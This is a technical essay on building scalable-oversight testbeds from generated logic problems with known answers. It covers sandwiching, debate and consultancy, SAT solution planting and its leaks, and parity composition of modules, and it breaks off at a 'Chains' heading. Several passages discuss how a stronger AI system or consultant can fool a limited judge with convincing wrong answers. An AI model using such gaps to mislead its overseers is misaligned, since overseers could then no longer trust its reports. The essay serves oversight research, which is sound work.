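# Building oversight testbeds from composed problems with known answers

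## What an oversight testbed must provide

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. Developers train today's language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs and the model is trained to produce outputs like the ones they preferred. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Developers need no raters when a program can check the output, for example by running tests on code. But *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that as tasks grow broader and more complex, automatic checks capture less of what matters, and many tasks are too fuzzy for such checks anyway. A person then has to judge the output, and may not be able to do so reliably. Researchers have proposed several ways to help that person, and they need a way to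 test which ones work.

An oversight testbed is a set of tasks in which a limited judge has to supervise a stronger AI system. The experimenter knows the right answers, but the judge does not. One way to build a testbed is to generate small problems with known answers, such as logic puzzles, and combine them until the resulting problem is too hard for the judge.

### The measurement problem and sandwiching

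Suppose an AI system drafts a contract of several thousand pages, a second system criticises it, and a human judge approves it. To check whether the judge was right, somebody would have to establish whether the contract is sound, and if anybody could do that easily, the second system would not have been needed. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that oversight methods are hard to verify in general because humans, by definition, struggle to evaluate performance on the tasks that require them. The judge's confidence is no substitute for this check, because judges can feel just as confident when they are wrong.

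The usual solution is sandwiching, which comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model, and the more closely it reproduces the more capable group's judgments, the better it has done. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot code supervise a coding model, and expert software engineers set the standard. In another, people who barely know French supervise a translation model.

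Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version that replaced the experts with the answer keys of two existing multiple-choice tests. MMLU is a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. QuALITY asks about texts of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the text. Participants could question a chat assistant in any way they liked. Working alone, they averaged 57% on MMLU and 49% on QuALITY, while the assistant alone scored at best 66% and 67%. Together they reached 75% and 77%, compared with published estimates of 90% and 93.5% for human experts.

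The participants were also overconfident, which they could not have noticed without the answer key. When their pooled vote carried the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

The experiment was small, with four participants per task and 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues had hired five participants per task but dropped one from each because those two beat the model unaided, scoring 84% and 89%. Dropping them is defensible, since the design calls for a judge who doesn't outperform the model, but their scores show how easily ordinary test questions fail to produce the gap.

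Sandwiching has a further weakness that matters more now than in 2021. If the top layer consists of experts, they can no longer fill that role once models overtake them. But the design only needs someone who knows the answer, even if they are less capable than the model. An experimenter who built the problem can know its answer without being able to solve it.

### Judges and protocols

The judge is the limited overseer who must decide whether an answer is right. The judge can be a person or, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weaker model. The judge sees the question and whatever the protocol reveals, but not the ground truth, which is the correct answer that the experimenter holds.

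*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems compete to win by taking turns making short statements to a judge, who picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In consultancy, the comparison case, one AI system argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) assigned their consultants the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

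A weak-to-strong experiment uses labels rather than arguments. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a small model label a set of examples, trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels, and scored the larger model's answers against the ground truth. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could have done.

### A small example: satisfiability

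All of these experiments depend on a gap between what it takes to find an answer and what it takes to check one. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, shows the gap in miniature. Take three variables, x, y and z, each either true or false, and four clauses:

1. x or y
2. (not x) or z
3. (not x) or (not z)
4. (not y) or (not z)

SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes every clause hold. Suppose the proposed values are x false, y true and z false. Clause 1 holds because y is true, clauses 2 and 3 hold because x is false, and clause 4 holds because z is false. Checking these values takes one look at each of the four clauses. Finding them takes longer, because only one of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations makes every clause hold.

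Trying every combination is easy with three variables, but each added variable doubles the number of combinations, while the work of checking a proposed solution grows only with the length of the formula. A formula with 100 variables has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, but if it has 400 clauses, a person could check a proposed solution by hand in an afternoon. Solving programs avoid most of the search by inference. In the three-variable formula, clauses 2 and 3 rule out x being true, because z would then have to be both true and false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 forces z to be false. No known program makes such inferences quickly enough on every large formula.

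In computer science, P is the class of problems that are quick to solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues use this distinction as an analogy for supervision, where people can often rate work they could not have produced.

Quick checking is a problem for the builder of a testbed, because if the judge can verify the AI system's solution in a minute, the judge has no need for debate or any other oversight method. Adding a fifth clause, "x or (not y)", excludes the one remaining combination, so the correct answer becomes "no solution". No single combination demonstrates that. The judge must either try all eight combinations or follow an argument: x has to be false, so y has to be true, but the fifth clause then requires y to be false. This argument has three steps, but one for a large formula can be too long for anyone to read and can contain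 a false step.

It helps to distinguish solving difficulty, the effort needed to find the right answer, from checking difficulty, the effort needed to tell whether a proposed answer or argument is right. Oversight experiments need tasks with high checking difficulty for the judge. A single SAT formula with a solution has very low checking difficulty, which is one reason to combine many small problems into a larger task.

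### The requirements

Six properties follow from what the experiments are meant to measure.

- The answer is certain. An error by the judge and an error in the answer key look identical in the results.
- The strong system can usually find the answer. Otherwise the judge has nothing to draw out of it. This rules out some tempting tasks: *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (SAT is one), and that apparent successes probably reflect something learned about the instances that actually occur.
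- The judge usually cannot find it unaided. The experimenter has to measure this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) makes the case for recording judges' beliefs before a debate, since accuracy afterwards may reflect only what they already knew.
- The experimenter can adjust the difficulty. Models improve quickly, and a fixed set of tasks that separates judge from model this year may not do so next year.
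- The experimenter can make fresh items at will. Published questions leak into training data, and weak-to-strong experiments need separate items for training and testing.
- Convincing wrong answers exist. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, and GPT-4 in the same role only 13%. With poor liars, almost any protocol looks safe.

A set of tasks can have all six properties and still produce a misleading score. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of their general capability and found that scores on many of the benchmarks rose with capability. For MT-Bench, which tests how well a chatbot's answers suit human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%. An oversight score could easily behave the same way, since a better model may raise the judge's accuracy simply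 by giving the right answer more often. A testbed should therefore also run the same items with the judge alone and with the judge seeing only the model's answer, and credit the protocol only with the accuracy it adds over these baselines.

### Three sources of tasks

Experts can write the questions. The standard example is GPQA, a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts score 34% after more than half an hour of web searching on average, while specialists in the field score 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes recognised in retrospect. The non-expert score suits a testbed because it is close to the 25% expected from random guessing. But even after that discount, specialists disagree with the answer key on about a quarter of the questions, and somebody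 has to work out whether the specialist or the key is wrong. The GPQA Diamond subset reduces this problem by keeping only the 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts missed.

Models have since outperformed the specialists. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* calls GPQA clearly saturated, and according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the company no longer runs the test on new models. The strong system in an oversight test is supposed to know the answers, so a high score isn't bad in itself, but it leaves few genuine model errors (at 96.3%, about seven questions in the whole set). Weaker models that might serve as judges have probably improved too. To find more errors, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) draws on GPQA and two other expert-level sets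 and keeps only questions on which two strong models disagree, so that at least one must be wrong. That left 620 instances across two pairs of models, and the supply will presumably shrink as models converge on the right answers.

Another approach is to hide information from the judge. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid writers to compose questions that require reading a whole text, then had annotators answer them with and without a tight time limit. They collected 6,737 questions at $9.10 each. Michael and colleagues let their debaters read the story and showed the judge only short quotations. This creates a knowledge gap for even a very capable judge, provided the judge has never read the story. In 91% of debates, the judge began with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer.

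The answers are less secure. Michael and colleagues estimated from the debaters' ratings of the questions that a perfect judge would match the answer key only about 92.5% of the time. They also thought the stories, which are in the public domain, were probably in GPT-4's training data. This did no harm because their judges were human, but an AI judge might have memorized the plot. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind raises the deeper objection that hiding a text only gives the debaters more knowledge than the judge, whereas future AI systems will probably also exceed their overseers in reasoning and persuasiveness.

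The remaining option is to compose the tasks from small generated problems. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) tested an oversight method on algorithmic problems, with a hand-coded program standing in for the human, so that experiments needed few resources and were easy to score. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) had models debate puzzles in which they must work out who is a truth-teller, who a liar and who a spy. A grading model received the correct solution and rated whether each debater's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing were sound. The known answers there help to grade the arguments as well as the final verdict.

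| Requirement | Expert-written questions (GPQA) | Hidden texts (QuALITY) | Composed problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain answer | Mostly; specialists match the key 65–74% of the time | Mostly; ceiling near 92.5% | Yes, if the generator has no bugs |
| Strong system finds it | Yes, up to 96% on Diamond | Yes; people with time to read reach 93.5% | Depends on size |
| Judge does not | Human non-experts: 34%. Weaker models: doubtful | Yes, if the judge has never met the text | Depends on size and on how the parts combine |
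| Adjustable difficulty | Hardly | Partly, through how much text the judge sees | Yes |
| Fresh items | Slow and costly | $9.10 each | Almost free |
| Convincing wrong answers | Come with the questions | Come with the questions | The experimenter must produce them |

Composed problems do best on certainty about the answers and supply of problems, which other sources cannot easily gain later. Their weaknesses are mostly engineering problems, except for the objection that puzzles are too unlike real work.

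Most experiments could go wrong on the entries that read "depends on size". Google DeepMind describes a tension in choosing the task. If the task is too simple, RLHF already handles it quite well and a new oversight method has nothing to add. If it is too complex for current systems, training with the new method "never gets off the ground". A small model acting as judge may also follow arguments so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise, and strong systems then learn little from debating each other. With a fixed question set, the experimenter can only hope to avoid these failures. With composed problems, the experimenter can run a pilot at several sizes and keep those at which the unaided judge scores near chance, the strong system is usually right, and the judge can still follow a single step of the argument.

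## Generating small problems with known answers

A composed task consists of modules, which are small problems whose answers the experimenter knows. The experimenter can choose an answer first and build the problem around it (planting), generate a problem without choosing its answer and have a program solve it exactly, or choose some facts and rules and derive what follows from them. These methods differ in whether they guarantee a single right answer and whether they can produce problems where the right answer is "no".

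### Planting, solving and deriving

To plant a solution in a SAT formula, the experimenter picks a value for every variable, generates random clauses, and throws away any clause that those values don't satisfy. The experimenter then knows, without running a solver, that the formula has at least one solution, whatever its size. But the formula may have other solutions too, and the answer to "does this formula have a solution?" is yes for every formula made this way.

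Generating and solving gives both kinds of answer, but it requires a complete solver, a program that either finds a solution or proves that none exists. To test whether a solution is unique, the experimenter adds a clause that excludes it and runs the solver again. The four-clause formula in the previous section had the solution x false, y true, z false. Adding the clause "x or (not y) or z", which excludes only those values, leaves the formula with no solution, so the original solution was unique. A bug in the solver could make it wrongly report that no solution exists, but many modern solvers can write out a proof that a much simpler program can check.

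But complete solvers can't finish on large hard formulas. Local search, which starts from a guess and changes one variable at a time, can find solutions but can't prove that there are none. Balyo and Chrpa (2018), in *Using Algorithm Configuration Tools to Generate Hard SAT Benchmarks*, describe how benchmark builders run a local search solver with a long time limit and discard whatever it fails to solve. This leaves only formulas that that solver can solve, which biases comparisons with other solvers. An experimenter who kept only the puzzles that a strong model solved would introduce the same bias.

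Forward derivation works differently. Suppose the facts are that Ann is tall and Ann is quiet, and the rules are "tall and quiet people are kind" and "kind people are patient". Applying the rules until nothing new appears yields "Ann is kind" and "Ann is patient", and the experimenter also gets a proof of known length for each. With plain if-then rules like these, the procedure finds every simple fact that follows, so "Ann is rich" does not follow. (Whether that makes it false or merely unknown is a convention, which the question has to state.)

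This fails when the rules include alternatives. If we add "Ann is a baker or a clerk", "bakers are rich" and "clerks are rich", then Ann must be rich, but no if-then rule fires because neither "Ann is a baker" nor "Ann is a clerk" is established. A builder who treated every underived statement as false would put a wrong answer in the key. The safe test is to give a complete solver all the facts and rules, plus "Ann is not rich". If the solver finds a contradiction, "Ann is rich" follows from the facts and rules.

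| Method | Is there a solution? | Is it unique? | "No" cases | Limit on size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plant | Always | Not guaranteed | None, unless the builder plants a contradiction | Almost none |
| Generate and solve | The solver decides | A second run decides | Yes, with a proof | What the solver can finish |
| Derive forward | Every derived conclusion is true | The set of conclusions is | Reliable only with plain if-then rules | Almost none |

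### Why simple planting gives the answer away

In 3-SAT, every clause contains three literals, each a variable or its negation. Random 3-SAT formulas are often easy to solve, but Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) showed experimentally in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* that they become hard with the right distribution and parameter values. The most important parameter is the number of clauses per variable. A solver quickly finds one of the many solutions when there are few clauses, and quickly runs into contradictions whatever it tries when there are many. The hardest formulas lie in between, near 4.27 clauses per variable, above which random formulas almost certainly have no solution. A module with 100 variables would therefore have about 427 clauses.

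Around this threshold, roughly half of random formulas have a solution, which suits a yes/no task. But Jia, Moore and Strain (2007), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, note that these formulas are so hard for complete solvers that nobody can generate large ones and filter out the unsolvable ones. Planting a solution avoids the filtering, but the simple form of planting reveals information about it.

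A clause on three variables x, y and z can negate any of them, which gives eight possible clauses. If the planted values are all true, they break only "(not x) or (not y) or (not z)". Of the seven remaining clauses, three contain one literal that is true under the planted values, three contain two, and one contains three, for a total of 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 true literals out of 21. Each literal in the formula therefore agrees with the planted value with probability 12/21 = 4/7, or about 57%, compared with 50% in a random formula. The same count holds for any other planted values.

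A majority vote uses this by counting how often each variable appears plain and how often negated, then guessing the value that makes the more common form true. At 4.27 clauses per variable, each variable appears about 13 times, and the vote is right for about 70% of variables. With 61 appearances (about 20 clauses per variable), it is right for about 87%. Local search can then correct the rest.

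The leak also affects yes/no tasks. If the builder plants all the solvable formulas and takes the unsolvable ones from randomly generated formulas, the planted ones will have more lopsided counts. For 100 variables near the threshold, a rough calculation suggests that one could identify the right label about 80% of the time from the lopsidedness alone.

Simple planting doesn't give a unique solution either. A variable's planted value is fixed only if some clause depends on it, meaning that the clause's other two literals are false. At 4.27 clauses per variable, each variable has on average 4.27 × 3/7 = 1.83 such clauses, and the chance of having none is about 16%. In a 100-variable formula, about 16 variables can therefore be flipped one at a time without violating a clause. The expected number of such variables falls below one only at about 11 clauses per variable, where the majority vote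 is already very strong.

To make the planted solution unique, the builder uses a solver to find a different solution, adds a clause that the new solution breaks and the planted one satisfies, and repeats this until no other solution remains. Full uniqueness is often more than the module needs. If the larger task uses only the value of one variable, say x₇, it's enough that x₇ has the same value in every solution. To check this when the planted value is true, the builder adds "not x₇" and confirms that the formula becomes unsolvable.

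### Repairing the leak

One fix is to plant two opposite solutions. *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* (2004), by Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, keeps only clauses satisfied both by the planted values and by their opposites. Each clause then has one or two true literals out of three, and on average exactly half of the literals are true, so the vote gives no information about the planted values. But according to Jia and colleagues, the local search program WalkSAT still solves these formulas in polynomial time, because once a few variables happen to match one of the two solutions, neighbouring variables become biased towards the same solution.

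Jia and colleagues instead plant one solution and make clauses with many true literals rarer. Their generator picks three random variables and chooses one of the seven clauses on them that the solution satisfies. A clause with t true literals has weight qᵗ, where the builder sets q. Setting q = 1 gives simple planting, while a smaller q favours clauses with only one true literal.

The right value follows from a short calculation. The total weight of the seven clauses is 3q + 3q² + q³. Multiplying each term by its number of true literals gives 3q + 6q² + 3q³, and dividing by three literals per clause gives the fraction that agree with the planted values:

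(q + 2q² + q³) / (3q + 3q² + q³)

Setting this to one half gives 2q + 4q² + 2q³ = 3q + 3q² + q³, which simplifies to q² + q − 1 = 0. The positive solution is q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. At that value each variable is equally likely to appear with either sign, and a majority vote does no better than guessing.

| q | Clauses with one true literal | With two | With three | Literals agreeing with the planted values |
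| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.618 | 57.3% | 35.4% | 7.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 63.2% | 31.6% | 5.3% | 47.4% |
| 0.3 | 75.2% | 22.6% | 2.3% | 42.4% |

When q is below 0.618, the majority vote favours the wrong values, and Jia and colleagues call such formulas deceptive. WalkSAT starts with random values, picks a broken clause, and flips one of that clause's variables, preferring flips that break few other clauses. The last column of the table gives the chance that an early flip moves towards the planted solution in a simplified version that picks the variable at random. This simplified search drifts towards the solution at q = 1 and away from it at q = 0.5, with no drift either way at q = 0.618.

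The experimental results are consistent with this. At 5.5 clauses per variable, WalkSAT's running time grew exponentially with the number of variables even for balanced formulas, and grew much faster for deceptive ones. With only 200 variables and q = 0.4, WalkSAT could not solve formulas with more than about five clauses per variable within 100 million flips. For zChaff, a complete solver, balanced formulas were about as hard as random formulas with no planted solution.

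Deceptive formulas have two drawbacks for a testbed. At low densities, they tend to have other solutions far from the planted one, and solvers find those easily. For q = 0.5, Jia and colleagues calculate that these alternatives should be gone by 5.6 clauses per variable. The second drawback is that a solver can reverse the majority vote and guess each variable's less common sign. At q = 0.3, 57.6% of the literals disagree with the planted values, so this works slightly better than the majority vote does against simple planting. A model trained on many such formulas could learn to do the same, so the balanced value of q is the better default.

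Even balanced formulas contain clues to the planted values. For two literals from the same clause, exactly one agrees with the planted values 61.8% of the time, compared with 50% in a random formula. Counting signs doesn't reveal this, but a method that pools evidence from many pairs might use it.

### Hard for which solver?

Balyo and Chrpa extended the idea by using a program to tune the generator. Their generator has four settings: the number of clauses per variable, and the probabilities of keeping a clause with one, two or three true literals. The program searched for settings that made a chosen solver start failing at the smallest possible problem size.

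The settings tuned against ProbSAT, a local search solver, use 7.8 clauses per variable and keep nearly every clause with one true literal but only 4% of those with two. By the calculation above, about 38% of the literals then agree with the planted values, which makes these formulas very deceptive. With ten minutes per formula, ProbSAT solved 2 of the 410 formulas generated with these settings. Glucose, a complete solver that records a new clause each time it reaches a contradiction, solved all 410. ProbSAT did better on ordinary random formulas near the threshold, solving all 410 while Glucose solved 284.

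Balyo and Chrpa report that leading local search solvers could fail on formulas with as few as 60 variables. This is weak evidence that such formulas are hard in general, because complete solvers handled formulas ten times larger from the same generators.

Formulas built from XOR constraints are the clearest example. An XOR constraint fixes whether an odd or even number of its variables are true. "An odd number of x, y and z are true" can be written as four 3-SAT clauses. Under a planted solution, one clause has three true literals and the others have one each, so exactly half of the 12 literals agree with the solution. The clue from pairs disappears too. Local search does badly because flipping a variable reverses the status of every constraint that contains it, and a set of values that breaks only one constraint can still be far from any solution.

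But anyone who recognises the constraints can solve them by Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding equations to cancel variables. For example, if an odd number of x, y and z are true, and an even number of x and y are true, then z must be true. A computer can solve for a thousand variables this way in well under a second.

XOR modules are attractive for a testbed because the builder can use elimination to count their solutions at any practical size, which makes uniqueness easy to certify. Unsolvable cases are also easy to plant. For example, "x and y differ", "y and z differ" and "x and z differ" can't all hold, and longer loops make the same kind of contradiction harder to spot. But the module's difficulty depends on whether the AI system can run code, or knows elimination and can carry it out without mistakes.

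Ordinary SAT problems also become easier for a system that can run code. Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Random SAT Instances*, planted several solutions at once in formulas with 1,000 variables. When they planted five or more, Kissat, a modern complete solver, usually finished within a second. They found their formulas intractable for Kissat only within narrow ranges of settings, with at least 800 variables and no more than two planted solutions. A strong system that can run such a solver will answer any module small enough for a person to read. Before measuring how hard the modules are, the experimenter therefore has to decide which tools the system and the judge get.

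### The October 2026 algorithms

Builders of hard puzzles have sometimes relied on theory, usually the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), instead of measuring difficulty. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It holds that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some fixed ε above zero.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes ETH. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's preprint as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, with Anthropic's model Claude as its author. The preprint's algorithm counts a formula's solutions, so in principle it also settles whether a solution is unique. Its exponent is of the order n · log log n / √(log n). The exponent divided by n approaches zero as n grows, which ETH rules out, but it does so extremely slowly.

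*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains where the slowness comes from. The algorithm turns the formula into a network in which every node is connected to every other, then repeatedly rewrites and merges groups of nodes. Each level of this procedure squares the required number of nodes but divides the exponent by only about √2. Halving the exponent therefore takes two levels, which raises the required number of nodes to the fourth power.

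The damage to theory is modest. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that most hardness results survive with slightly smaller exponents under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker conjecture from 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms are consistent with it. Suppose a builder can translate any 3-SAT formula of size s into a puzzle of size n, where n is about s². ETH ruled out any algorithm for the puzzle whose running time has an exponent growing more slowly than √n, while the weaker conjecture rules out only exponents of n^(1/2−ε). A puzzle paper that cites ETH needs this correction, but its conclusion usually stands.

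Anthropic's algorithm changes nothing for formulas of practical size. Majdoddin calculates how large a formula must be before its proved running time beats those of the best known alternatives. In the easier case of one clause per variable, the original version needs about 2^33,858 clauses, and an improved version about 2^420. The observable universe, by comparison, contains roughly 2^266 atoms. For 3-SAT in general, the improved version needs an estimated 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Better engineering would not be enough, because no algorithm in the broad class that Majdoddin analyses can gain below about 2^6,000 variables.

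ETH and its replacement both concern the worst formulas as n grows without limit, whereas a testbed uses a random sample at one size, so neither implies that a particular 100-variable formula is hard. Guan and colleagues treat the refutation as a reason for caution about building oversight methods on unproven cryptographic assumptions. Testbed builders have even less reason to rely on such assumptions, because they can run the current solvers and models on the modules in an afternoon.

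### Puzzles in words

A judge who reads English needs modules in English. The clause "x or (not y) or z" means the same as "if y is true and x is not, then z is true". With English statements in place of the variables, it becomes "If the baker is tall and the clerk is not quiet, then the pilot is rich". Richardson and Sabharwal used this kind of translation in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2022). They argued that sets of rules sampled uniformly at random are not necessarily hard, and that earlier tests of models' reasoning did not account for this. They therefore drew on existing work on sampling hard SAT formulas and expressed the sampled formulas in natural language.

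Grid puzzles read more naturally. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo live in houses 1, 2 and 3, and each owns one pet: a cat, a dog or a fish. The builder plants an arrangement, with Ana and the fish in house 1, Ben and the cat in house 2, and Cleo and the dog in house 3. Four clues that are true of it are:

1. Ben lives immediately to the right of Ana.
2. The dog lives in house 3.
3. Cleo owns the dog.
4. Ana does not own the cat.

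To certify the puzzle, the builder translates it into SAT. Nine variables record which person lives in which house, and nine more record where each pet lives. Some clauses require every house to have exactly one person and one pet. Clue 2 becomes a single literal, and clue 4 becomes three clauses, one per house, that rule out Ana and the cat living together. The solver finds the planted arrangement. The builder excludes it, runs the solver again, and finds no other solution, so the clues allow only one of the 3! × 3! = 36 possible arrangements.

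The same test shows whether every clue is needed. Without clue 4, Ana and Ben could swap pets, and dropping any other clue also allows a second arrangement. ZebraLogic, a 2025 set of 1,000 such puzzles for testing language models, starts with clues that are true of a planted arrangement and removes them as long as the solution stays unique. This combines planting, which ensures a solution exists, with exact solving, which ensures there is only one. Its largest puzzles have six houses and six attributes, which allows 720⁶ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁷) arrangements, though a solver needs to examine only a tiny fraction of them.

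Other projects widen the range of puzzles. SynLogic (2025) covers 35 kinds of logic task with adjustable difficulty, and simple rules check the answers. PuzzleClone (2025) rewrites existing puzzles as formal specifications for an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to numbers and other kinds of data. A program then varies the details and constraints to produce new puzzles. Variety matters because a model can learn patterns specific to a single generator. But every new kind of puzzle needs a new translation into logic, which can contain mistakes.

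The uniqueness test catches some translation mistakes. If the builder forgets to encode that each house has only one person, the solver may find extra solutions and the puzzle fails the test. A translation that is too strict is more dangerous because the test can miss it. Suppose the English clue is that Ben lives "to the right of" Ana, but the code requires him to live immediately to her right. The solver may then certify a unique answer to a puzzle that has two, because it checks only the formula, not whether the formula matches the English.

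Fixed sentence templates reduce this risk but make the prose repetitive. Having a language model paraphrase the clues brings the risk back. A language model that writes both the generator and the solver can also put the same misunderstanding into both. It's safer to have somebody else write a second checker from the English rules alone. For small puzzles, this checker can try every arrangement (all 36 in the example) and compare its count with the solver's. A disagreement points to a fault in the code or the wording, and the puzzle is small enough for a person to work out which.

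## Combining small problems into one task

A single 20-variable SAT formula is too easy for an oversight experiment, because a judge can check a solution in minutes. Combining sixteen such formulas as modules of one task gives the judge a longer job. A composition rule determines the answer to the whole task from the answers to its modules, so an experimenter who has certified every module also knows the final answer. The rule also determines how quickly a judge's small mistakes add up, and whether a judge can find every error by checking one module at a time.

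### When every part must hold

Under one rule, the task's answer is "yes" only if every module has some property, for example if all 16 formulas have a solution. If the builder draws the formulas at random and each has a 50% chance of having a solution, all 16 will have one in only one task out of 65,536, so a judge who always answers "no" is almost always right. The builder should instead make half of the tasks entirely from solvable formulas and plant exactly one unsolvable formula in each of the others.

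Suppose a judge has time to examine b of the k modules, picks them at random, and makes no mistakes on them. The judge finds a single planted flaw with probability b/k, which is 25% for 4 modules out of 16. A judge who approves every task in which they find no flaw is right on all the sound tasks and a quarter of the flawed ones, or 62.5% overall if half the tasks are flawed. With two flaws per flawed task, the chance of finding at least one rises to 45%.

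A judge who examines every module but is right about each only 90% of the time has the opposite problem. This judge passes all 16 modules of a sound task only 18.5% of the time (0.9¹⁶), and so rejects more than four sound tasks in five. A critic can help both judges a lot by naming the flawed module, which leaves them one module to check instead of 16.

### Parity

Parity is whether the number of modules with the answer "yes" is odd or even. Changing any one module's answer changes the final answer, so a judge who has solved 15 modules and knows nothing about the last one can only guess. *Average-Case Complexity* uses this fact to prove Yao's XOR lemma. Roughly, if every program of a given size errs on some fraction of a problem's inputs, then somewhat smaller programs do barely better than guessing at the parity of the answers for many independent inputs.

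If a judge gets each module right with probability p, independently, the parity is right whenever the number of mistakes is even. For two modules this means both right or both wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + (2p − 1)²)/2

The quantity 2p − 1 is called the advantage. It is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a judge who is always right. As Brody, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *A Strong XOR Lemma for Randomized Query Complexity*, note, the advantages of independent bits multiply, so for k modules the parity is right with probability

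(1 + (2p − 1)ᵏ)/2

A more intuitive argument gives the same number. Suppose the judge is always right on 80% of modules and flips a coin on the other 20%, so p = 0.9. The parity is certain to be right if all k modules are in the first group, which happens with probability 0.8ᵏ. Otherwise it is right half the time.

| Modules (k) | Parity right, p = 0.9 | All k modules right, p = 0.9 | Single flaw found by checking 4 modules |
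| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | – |
| 4 | 0.705 | 0.656 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.584 | 0.430 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.514 | 0.185 | 0.25 |

Parity also requires the strong system to be very accurate on each module. To get the parity of 16 modules right 90% of the time, it needs to be right on 99.3% of modules. Brody and colleagues proved that no general method avoids this requirement. For any yes/no function, computing the parity of k instances with error ε takes on the order of k times as many queries as computing one instance with error ε/k, where a query reads one bit of the input. The theorem limits queries, not computing time, so it rules out skipping modules but not solving them faster.

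The formula holds only if the bits are independent. *Strong XOR Lemma for Communication with Bounded Rounds* (2022) notes that independence is what makes the terms cancel, and that with dependent bits the advantage may not shrink as desired. If a judge gets every module right in half of the tasks and 80% of modules right in the other half, the average over modules is still 90%, but the judge gets the parity of 16 modules right 75% of the time instead of 51.4%. This pattern is likely when a judge either understands a method or doesn't, so the experimenter has to measure accuracy on whole tasks as well as on modules.

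### A 16-module example

Later sections return to the following task. The builder makes it in five steps:

1. Draw 85 random three-literal clauses on 20 variables, which is close to the threshold of 4.27 clauses per variable.
2. Try all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of values, and keep the formula only if exactly one of them makes every clause hold.
3. Pick one variable at random as the formula's output. Its value in the solution is the module's bit, 1 for true and 0 for false.
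4. Repeat until there are 16 modules, with no variables in common.
5. Ask whether the number of 1s among the 16 bits is odd or even.

The whole task has 320 variables and 1,360 clauses. Exhaustive search takes about a second for each small formula and needs only a few lines of code, so the answer key doesn't depend on a SAT solver being free of bugs.

The second step discards many formulas. Žnidarič, in *Single-solution Random 3-SAT Instances*, filtered random formulas in the same way and found that those with exactly one solution are most common near the threshold. They get harder to solve as the density falls, with no peak in the middle, but they also become very rare. To collect 1,000 of them with 40 variables and three clauses per variable, Žnidarič solved about 10 billion random formulas. The builder avoids this problem by using 20 variables and 85 clauses, which makes the modules somewhat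 easier.

The experimenter tells everyone that each formula has exactly one solution, so any 20 values that satisfy all 85 clauses establish the module's bit. A person who spends five seconds on each clause needs about seven minutes to check one module and just under two hours to check all 16. To defend the wrong final answer, an AI system that supplies its solutions has to report a wrong bit in at least one module, and its values for that module must break at least one clause. A judge with half an hour can check four modules, which gives a 25% chance of checking the false one if there is only one. Without solutions to check, the judge would have to solve all 16 modules to do better than guessing.

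Parity also protects the task against weak shortcuts. As the previous section described, counting how often each variable appears plain and negated can reveal part of a planted solution, and filtering doesn't necessarily remove this leak. But even if guessing each bit by majority vote were right 70% of the time, the parity of 16 such guesses would be right 50.00002% of the time, provided the mistakes are independent.

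Grid puzzles would also work as modules in place of SAT formulas. Each bit would come from the answer to a question such as "does Ben own the cat?", and the builder would have to balance the yes and no answers.

### Chains

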